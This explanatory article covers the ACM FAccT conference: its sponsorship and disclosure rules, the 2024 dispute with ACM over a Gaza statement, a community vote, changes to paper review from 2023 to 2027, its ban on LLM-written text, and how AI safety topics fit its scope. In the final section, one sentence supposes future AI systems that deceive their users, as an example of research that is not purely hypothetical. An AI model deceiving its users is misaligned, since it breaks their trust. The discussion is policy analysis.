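The lack of limits on the Steering Committee matters because the committee votes on sponsors. In 2023, 18 of its 72 members had ties to companies that often sponsor the conference, including seven with ties to Microsoft. The committee is now much smaller, but its rules don't prevent a similar concentration of such ties.

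Approval has also become easier for new sponsors. Under the 2022 procedure, the Steering Committee voted on every new sponsor. Now it votes only if at least two members object, which was previously the rule for returning sponsors, and it accepts the sponsor unless a majority votes against it.

FAccT has only partly kept its promise to be open about its finances. Its bylaws say it should post its spending and its income, broken down by sponsor, online. Under the current sponsorship policy, the General Chairs present a projected budget at the town hall and share the final figures on the conference's Slack channel. Slack is online, but outsiders cannot simply look up what companies pay. The most recent detailed accounts on the public website appear to be from 2022. In July 2026, nearly three years after the vote, FAccT's governing documents page still listed the review's recommendations as awaiting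 approval.

FAccT's outdated disclosure page also omits everyone who has served only on the Steering Committee. Three of the six people it covers, Maria De-Arteaga, Seth Lazar and Berk Ustun, report research money from Google, OpenAI or Amazon. That money would not count under the limit on company members, which applies only to employees.

Young, now on the Executive Committee, has no company funding to declare except a 2020 internship at Microsoft Research. Young's employer, the research institute Data & Society, receives money from Luminate and the MacArthur Foundation, which both sponsored FAccT in 2022. Luke Stark, who co-wrote the 2021 letter with Young, became a Program Chair for 2026. Even so, the conference has not adopted most of the critics' proposals.

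FAccT has slightly loosened its rules on parties. In its *Statement Regarding Sponsorship and Financial Support* for 2023, it told sponsors not to organise parties or events alongside the conference. It now says it does not support events for recruitment, brand promotion or similar aims, and it is reviewing its wider policy.

### ACM and the statement on Gaza

None of these rules apply to ACM, though FAccT depends on it more than on any sponsor. ACM's 2022 grant was about three times the biggest sponsor's contribution, and ACM covers the loss if a conference runs over budget.

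The Executive Committee gave its account of the 2024 dispute in a report on FAccT's website. On 18 April it received a request for a statement about Gaza. On 24 May it released a statement on AI warfare, which drew private and public responses. Four days later it withdrew the statement, apologised for it and called for an end to the Israeli invasion of Gaza. The committee does not explain what people objected to.

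On 29 May, ACM told the committee that ACM policy did not allow conferences to make such statements and instructed it to take down any that broke the policy. The committee kept its statement up and, on 1 June, added a note that its statements did not represent ACM's views. On 3 July, a committee representative met ACM's chief executive, Vicki Hanson, and learned that ACM would not approve the 2025 conference until the statement on Israel and Gaza came off the website.

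ACM cited its policy. The committee linked to a passage in the amended version ending "has appropriate standing or expertise", so ACM probably wants its units to speak only on subjects they know professionally. A computing society has good reason to be careful about commenting on a war, especially if people might mistake a conference's view for the society's. But the added note addressed that confusion and ACM still insisted, so it probably had other concerns too.

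The committee's strongest objection was procedural. The earliest version of the policy that the committee could find online dated from April 2024, and ACM had neither consulted FAccT about it nor announced it to the committee. According to the committee, that version clearly did not cover individual conferences. ACM extended the policy to conferences on 21 June, more than three weeks after the statement appeared. If the committee's account is right, ACM had little basis for its first instruction and enforced the amended policy retrospectively in July.

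The committee also suspected ACM of objecting to the statement's viewpoint, and wrote that there was "some evidence" of this but did not present any. An earlier statement offers limited support for the suspicion. In 2023, FAccT called on governments to act on the harms of AI in a statement signed by the Executive Committee and more than 250 other people, and the committee mentions no complaint from ACM about it. But ACM may not have had a policy then, and AI regulation is much closer to a computing society's expertise than a war is.

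With the Steering Committee's approval, the Executive Committee replaced the Gaza statement with its report. It acknowledged that ACM had been a generous supporter. It reasoned that the episode called FAccT's independence into question, but that the plan's other goals all favoured holding the conference on time. It also planned to complain to the ACM Council. The Steering Committee was to discuss leaving ACM or finding another legal backer, and a subcommittee was to write FAccT's own policy on public statements.

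FAccT has stayed with ACM. The 2025 conference in Athens and the 2026 conference in Montréal were both ACM events. If the Steering Committee discussed leaving, it does not seem to have announced a result. In July 2026, the governing documents page listed no policy on public statements.

In June 2025, the menu beside FAccT's *Sponsors and Supporters* page still listed Executive Committee statements on AI warfare and on technology and human rights. ACM may therefore have tolerated statements on technology and objected only to the one about Gaza. However, the committee had withdrawn its warfare statement before ACM intervened, so that menu entry may lead only to a record of what happened.

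### The Polis vote on the conference's future

Company money came up again at the Athens town hall in June 2025, where an attendee who criticised it received a standing ovation. Opinion was more divided in the online vote that Dudy and colleagues held that summer.

The opening statements from the CRAFT session completed prompts such as "FAccT is" and "FAccT should not". The researchers reached most of the 128 voters through the conference's Slack channel and mailing list. Voters could agree, disagree or pass on each statement but could not reply to one another directly. They cast 4,531 votes. The researchers discarded two unclear entries and analysed 59 statements, including those that voters had added.

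| Statement, shortened | Agree | Disagree | Pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run local meetups for people who cannot get visas | 71% | 0% | 29% |
| Offer more ways to meet people | 68% | 4% | 27% |
| Set prices by countries' income | 68% | 14% | 19% |
| Reduce sponsorship by ending financial support for attendees | 3% | 72% | 25% |
| Take industry money, but only the minimum needed to operate | 38% | 28% | 35% |
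| Refuse sponsorship from big corporations | 34% | 43% | about 23% |
| Make the conference free for PhD students | 38% | 36% | about 26% |

Voters widely agreed on general aims. For instance, 89% agreed that FAccT should be open and welcoming. 59% called it US-centric. Neither side had a majority on corporate sponsorship, and the gap between them was small. At most 128 people voted on that question, and even a random sample of that size could not reliably show which side was larger.

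Some of the clearer results are hard to interpret because the statements combined two ideas. The 72% who opposed ending support for attendees evidently value travel grants, but they may not want companies to pay for them. Similarly, 72% agreed that FAccT should both examine the prominence of corporate papers and include more people and topics from outside the US and Europe. No more than 50 people voted on that statement.

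Dudy and colleagues collected no demographic information, so they could not tell how well the voters represented the community. More than half of the voters joined after the final reminder, and only nine people returned to vote on newer statements, so those statements received fewer votes. Someone with two devices could have voted twice. But anonymity may have made it easier to disagree with a view that an audience had just applauded. The vote also covered subjects that the official post-conference survey had largely left out, including industry's role and the conference's focus on the West.

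The researchers' draft report for FAccT's leaders highlighted the practical proposals with the most agreement, including local meetups, prices based on national income, poster sessions, less plastic waste and more attention to visas when choosing a location. FAccT already subsidised some registrations, and the researchers advised keeping financial support for attendees. They also advised discussing company funding further. Dudy and colleagues wanted the next round to include a visible response from the leadership. Neither committee appears to have published one.

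## Focus areas and revised papers, 2023 to 2027

Successive teams of Program Chairs changed how FAccT sorts and reviews papers. Submissions also rose, from 725 in 2024 to 985 in 2026, and accepted papers rose from about 175 to 325.

### From nine subject areas to six focus areas

In 2023 the chairs still used subject areas, as they had since abolishing the tracks. That year's committee page lists 97 Area Chairs under nine headings. The five computing headings (algorithm development, evaluation, applications, human factors, and privacy and security) had 69. Law and policy had 11, philosophy and the social sciences had seven each, and historical and cultural critiques had three.

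The 2024 chairs reduced the nine headings to six. In that year's call, some of the six still named a discipline or scholarly tradition, such as "Philosophy" and "Critical studies". The 2025 chairs renamed these two "normative foundations and implications" and "power and practice", which describe a paper's questions more than its author's discipline. The names have stayed the same since, and the definitions have changed little.

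| Focus area | What it covers | Accepted papers, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations and evaluation practices | Audits and other assessments of existing systems and their effects, and the methods for making them | 115 |
| Experiences and interactions | How people use, perceive and are affected by real or envisioned systems, including design methods and studies of organisations | 78 |
| Power and practice | Norms and power relations around computing, drawing on history, anthropology, sociology and cultural studies | 40 |
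| System development and deployment | Designing, building, deploying or theoretically analysing systems, for example to make them fairer or safer | 32 |
| Law and policy | Public and private regulation, governance and legal doctrine, and how well they work | 30 |
| Normative foundations and implications | What is right or justified in computing, drawing on philosophy and on social studies of science | 30 |

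The labels help determine who reviews a paper. For 2025, FAccT (2024) asked reviewers and Area Chairs to choose their own focus areas and let them bid on any paper with at least one area in common. They bid by reading abstracts and marking the papers they were eager, or not eager, to review. According to the Area Chair guide, FAccT (2024), software used these preferences to propose assignments, which Area Chairs could adjust. Each paper normally went to three reviewers and one Area Chair.

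The labels worked less well than the chairs had hoped. In their report on the 2025 review, the chairs wrote that more than half of submissions carried the "evaluations" label, which made it "somewhat uninformative" (FAccT, 2025). Authors could choose several labels, and the chairs had just widened this one to include safety, privacy, explainability, and studies of cultural, environmental, social or economic impact. A statistician testing a credit model and an anthropologist assessing a data centre's effects on a town could both use it, although their papers need very different reviewers.

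The 2026 chairs kept the six areas but had authors name a primary and a secondary one, as in 2024. They also moved to OpenReview, which can compare papers with potential reviewers' publications. Assignments then depended on bids, these publications and focus areas together, so a vague focus area mattered less. But the comparison relies on publications that OpenReview can find through a reviewer's profile, so scholars who publish mainly in books or law reviews may be harder to match.

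### The 2026 review

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submissions | 725 | 812 | 985 |
| Rejected without review | not reported | 48 | 52 |
| Accepted | about 175 | 218 | 325 |
| Acceptance rate | 24.1% | 26.8% | 33% |
| Reviewers | not reported | almost 700 | 640 |
| Time for authors to answer reviews | 48 hours | 6 days | 3 days |

The 2026 FAccT chairs reported that they rejected 52 of the 985 papers without review for breaking submission rules, such as those on anonymity and length, and sent the other 933 to reviewers. Authors received the first reviews on 20 February and had three days to point out errors in a reply of up to 5,000 characters. After the reviewers discussed these replies, the Area Chairs accepted 109 papers and sent 304 back for revision, which leaves about 520 rejected.

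Until then, reviewers had generally been expected to reject papers that needed significant changes. Now authors had three and a half weeks and an extra page for revisions, and they could include a cover letter explaining their changes. Reviewers then had slightly over a week to read the new version. FAccT accepted 216 of the 304 papers (71%), and these made up two-thirds of all accepted papers.

Some of the 216 papers accepted after revision would probably have been accepted without it. At the 2025 acceptance rate, FAccT would have accepted about 264 of the 985 submissions, 155 more than it accepted in the first round. On that estimate, revision added about 60 papers, and most of the others would have been accepted anyway, though perhaps in a worse state. The estimate assumes that submissions were about as good in both years. The 2026 chairs attributed the higher acceptance rate to good submissions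 as well as revision, and the 2025 chairs had also credited good submissions for their smaller increase, but neither team gave a measure of quality.

The chairs acknowledged that they had squeezed two rounds of review into three months, to give authors time to get visas, and that some reviews were too thin to be useful. They also had too few reviewers. They wrote that the pool had not grown in line with submissions, and it was in fact smaller than in 2025. Reviewers handled 4.4 papers each on average, up from roughly 3.3 in 2025 if each paper had three reviews that year. A small group of reviewers and Area Chairs stopped responding, so the Program Chairs had to find emergency replacements.

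Some authors could not understand why an Area Chair had recommended rejecting a paper with positive scores. Area Chairs may do this. Their 2026 guide, FAccT (2025), compares them to the acting editors of a journal but urges caution. Area Chairs who disagree with the reviewers should seek more reviews, write one themselves and make an "extremely strong case" to the Program Chairs. The guide mentions strong papers that Area Chairs have saved in this way, but gives no example of one they rejected against the reviewers' advice. With so little time and so few reviewers, it would have been hard to take all these steps for every disputed paper.

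The 88 authors or teams whose revised papers were rejected had a different complaint, since some had made every change the Area Chair requested. The chairs replied that making these changes is necessary but not sufficient for acceptance. Changes can expose an older flaw or make a paper less coherent, so reviewers have to judge the new version afresh. Journals work similarly, but many computer scientists are used to conferences where a request for changes means the paper is close to acceptance. The chairs advised their successors to explain this to authors beforehand.

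### Changes for 2027

The 2027 chairs lengthened the review process from 13 weeks to 20. According to FAccT's call, papers were due on 3 November 2026, first decisions are due on 22 December, and final decisions are due on 23 March 2027. Nearly all the extra time comes after the first decision. Authors have more than five weeks to revise, and the final decision comes almost eight weeks after the revision deadline. The first round still takes about seven weeks, so the reviewers' initial workload may be no easier.

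First decisions now distinguish major from minor revision, which could give authors a better idea of their chances. However, neither the call nor the 2027 author guide, FAccT (2026), defines the two, and papers in both groups go back to the reviewers. The guide also introduces Senior Area Chairs, who help the Program Chairs check that final decisions are consistent. An Area Chair can also rely on a Senior Area Chair's judgement about a revised paper.

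Another change may leave some authors worse off. In 2026, all authors whose papers went to review could answer the reviewers before the first decision. In 2027, authors see the reviews and the decision together, and only those invited to revise can send a rebuttal with the new version. If a reviewer misreads a paper and the Area Chair rejects it in December, the author can't correct the mistake, because FAccT does not hear appeals. The change does save reviewers a round of discussion, and they may need the lighter workload.

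To find more reviewers, the chairs now require all authors to sign up to review, and may reject a paper if they don't. The author guide still only encourages one author per paper to sign up. The call also requires reviewers to have reviewed before, which was only recommended in 2026, so some authors may have to sign up even though they aren't eligible to review.

### Whether the process suits every discipline

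Evaluations and experiences made up 59% of the papers accepted in 2026, while law and normative foundations had just over 9% each. The chairs did not publish submissions by area, so these figures cannot show whether reviewers favoured some fields. If a quarter of submissions had evaluations as their primary area, FAccT accepted about 47% of those papers, well above the overall rate of 33%. If half did, it accepted about 23%. The 2025 figure of more than half doesn't show which share is closer, because authors could choose several labels that year.

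Other ACM conferences publish more detailed data on their decisions. CSCW, a conference on how people work together through computers, reported decisions by type of contribution for one of its 2026 submission rounds. It accepted 10 of 51 design papers and 36 of 92 mixed-methods papers. *Insights Into the Papers Track (Assisted) Desk Rejections*, by Mayer, Freeman and Zaga, breaks down first-round decisions by subcommittee for CHI, a large conference on human-computer interaction. Such figures show where to look for bias, but they cannot prove it, because one group's papers may simply be weaker.

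Fewer authors now use the non-archival option. In 2025, 11 of the 218 accepted papers (5%) appeared as abstracts, compared with the 17% that Laufer and colleagues found for the first four years. Perhaps more lawyers and social scientists are happy to publish in FAccT's proceedings, or perhaps they now make up a smaller share of authors. In 2024 the chairs would consider requests to switch to the non-archival option after submission, but since 2025 authors have had to make a final choice when they submit.

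Papers in every field are limited to 14 single-column pages, not counting references. Authors can add an appendix of any length, but reviewers don't have to read it. This rule suits an experiment with extra tables better than a legal or historical argument, which is hard to follow when a third of it is in an appendix. Lawyers can use their own citation style only in non-archival papers.

Formatting is a smaller obstacle. FAccT accepts papers prepared in Microsoft Word or LaTeX, a typesetting system common in computer science but rare in law and the humanities. The 2025 chairs found that many Word users struggled with the template and recommended detailed guidance for them. For 2026, FAccT (2025) posted a step-by-step walkthrough for LaTeX but only linked to instructions for Word. In the 2027 author guide, FAccT strongly recommends LaTeX and warns that formatting errors, "especially when using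 Microsoft Word", lead to automatic rejection. In 2024, authors could also submit a plain single-column document in Times New Roman and use the template only if the paper was accepted. The current guide no longer offers this option, although it would solve most of the problem.

Reviewers and Area Chairs flagged 45 papers for ethics concerns in 2025, most often because a study of human subjects did not mention approval by an ethics committee. The chairs noted that requirements for such approval vary between disciplines, institutions and countries, and suggested that reviewers raise these concerns in the review itself, where authors can answer them.

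The chairs have tried to protect unfamiliar kinds of work. Under the 2026 reviewer guide (FAccT, 2026), reviewers should not criticise methods for being too simple or mark a paper down for not using the latest models. The 2025 chairs made the review forms public so that authors outside the committee would know as much about the process as those on it.

### Text written by language models

FAccT has also become stricter than ACM about the use of AI in writing. Since the 2026 edition, authors may not use large language models, the systems behind chatbots, to generate text for a paper. They may use these models for formatting, grammar and fluency if they disclose it. Every paper must include a statement on generative AI use, even if there was none, and hiding such use is grounds for rejection.

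In their report, the 2026 chairs attributed the ban to ACM's policies at the time, which seems to be a mistake. The ACM (2023) authorship policy allowed generated text if authors fully disclosed it. The 2026 author guide, FAccT (2026), presents the ban as FAccT's own addition, made "given the values of the conference".

ACM has since moved further away. *Policies on Generative AI, LLMs, and Related Tools*, from the computing education conference SIGCSE TS, quotes ACM's updated policy. Authors no longer have to disclose AI help with writing, but they must describe in the methods section any use of AI in the research itself, such as coding or data analysis. They are responsible for errors from any source. The 2027 FAccT chairs cited the new policy, dated May 2026, and kept their ban.

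Together, the two sets of rules allow FAccT authors to use a model to write an experiment's code and analyse its results, if they disclose this, but not to draft the paragraph that reports those results. The ban on drafting covers much more of a philosopher's or historian's work, because their research consists largely of the written argument.

The organisers justify the statement partly by citing other conferences' trouble with machine-written submissions. A general co-chair of RecSys 2027, an ACM conference on recommender systems, takes the opposite view in *ACM’s New AI Policy Is Almost Right* (2026), arguing that bans reward authors who hide their use of AI and are hard to enforce, and that readers should care whether a paper is correct and reproducible. The co-chair, who admits that an AI wrote most of the post, also expects a flood of "polished bad papers" that waste reviewers' time.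 Reviewers are already scarce, so the prospect of such a flood is a good reason for FAccT to be cautious.

The 2026 review supports the worry about enforcement. Some reviewers and Area Chairs suspected undisclosed AI use and spent time policing it instead of assessing the research. The chairs asked their successors for a systematic way to handle such cases. The 2027 guide makes authors personally responsible for everything they submit and treats false content as grounds for rejection, but it has no procedure for deciding whether a model wrote a passage. Reviewers can check whether a cited paper exists, but they usually can't tell whether a model drafted a paragraph. The rule's limits are also unclear. The blog post for 2026 authors banned using AI to "wholesale generate text", while the author guide has no such qualifier, and neither explains whether authors may write in another language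 and have a model translate the paper.

Reviewers face a similar ban. For 2025 the chairs only referred them to ACM's policy, but since 2026 they have told reviewers not to write reviews with language models, because peer review should be a dialogue between people.

### AI safety and hypothetical concerns

ACM FAccT's call for papers used to describe the field as fairness, accountability and transparency in computational systems, but since 2025 it has used the phrase "responsible, safe, ethical, and trustworthy computing". The 2025 call added several topics from AI safety, the study of how to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm. These included red teaming (attacking a system on purpose to find its faults) and value alignment (making a system act in line with human values).

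The 2025 list also included "Technical approaches to AI safety". This became "Sociotechnical approaches to AI safety" in the 2026 call, and the 2027 chairs kept that wording. None of the calls explains the change. The new wording suggests that a paper on a training method for making a model safer should also deal with the people who use the model or the institutions that control it. Purely technical work may still be eligible, since the list is not exhaustive and the systems area still covers work that makes models "safe".

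The 2025 chairs also added the Strategic Plan's limit on "purely hypothetical" work to the call for papers, which had not included it in 2024. FAccT therefore invited AI safety researchers in 2025 but excluded some of their work.

According to the 2026 and 2027 calls, the limit exists because FAccT wants to shape "real-world" issues. Another argument for it is that reviewers can check a claim about an existing system against data, documents or users' experience, but have much less to go on when nobody has built the system. Each paper about a hypothetical system also takes up reviewers' time that could go to a study of people already being harmed. Some members feel strongly about this. After the 2024 conference in Rio de Janeiro, the newsletter writer Alix described in *What the FAccT?* a simmering conflict between effective altruists, accused of treating harm as "an abstract numbers game",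 and researchers concerned with the dignity of people affected now. This is the account of one attendee who openly takes a side, though Alix also had a long and informative conversation with someone from AI safety.

The main argument against the limit is that preventing harm often requires studying it before it happens. By the time a system exists, companies may have deployed it and regulators may have less influence. AI also changes quickly, so a concern that is hypothetical when an author submits in November could be real when the conference meets in June. Philosophers and lawyers also routinely use invented cases to test a principle or a rule, and a reviewer from another field might mistake this method for an out-of-scope subject.

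CRAFT is more open to speculation. Its themes in ACM FAccT's call include "World-Building and Imagined Sociotechnical Futures", which covers work on how computing might operate in more just or liberated worlds. Hopeful speculation therefore has a place at the conference, though not in the published research. The theme does not obviously cover imagined disasters.

The limit's effect depends on how people read "purely". On a narrow reading, it excludes little of value. A researcher worried about future systems that deceive their users can test whether current models do so, or study how a regulator would respond, and neither project is purely hypothetical. But a reviewer who reads the word broadly could dismiss any paper about a large-scale risk that has not yet occurred.

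Almost no public evidence shows which reading reviewers use. On FAccT's published review form, apparently written for 2025, reviewers rate a paper's relevance from one to five. The form suggests consulting the list of topics but does not mention the hypothetical limit. Scope can also affect how reviewers judge quality, because they have to consider whether the research "holistically considers the sociotechnical nature" of the systems it studies. A technical safety paper that doesn't do this could therefore lose marks for both relevance and quality. An Area Chair who is unsure about a paper's relevance can tick a box on the Area Chair form to ask to discuss it with the Program Chairs.

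Under the 2025 reviewer guide (FAccT, 2024), the Program Chairs can also reject out-of-scope papers before review. They don't seem to do this often. In their reports, the chairs attribute the 48 early rejections in 2025 and the 52 in 2026 to formatting, anonymity and other submission rules, and do not mention scope. If the scope limit keeps many papers out, it probably does so through reviewers' scores, which FAccT does not publish.

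Under FAccT's 2023 guidelines, reviewers who thought a paper was out of scope had to justify that judgement. On the later form, comments on relevance are optional, so a reviewer can give an AI safety paper the lowest relevance score without explaining why.
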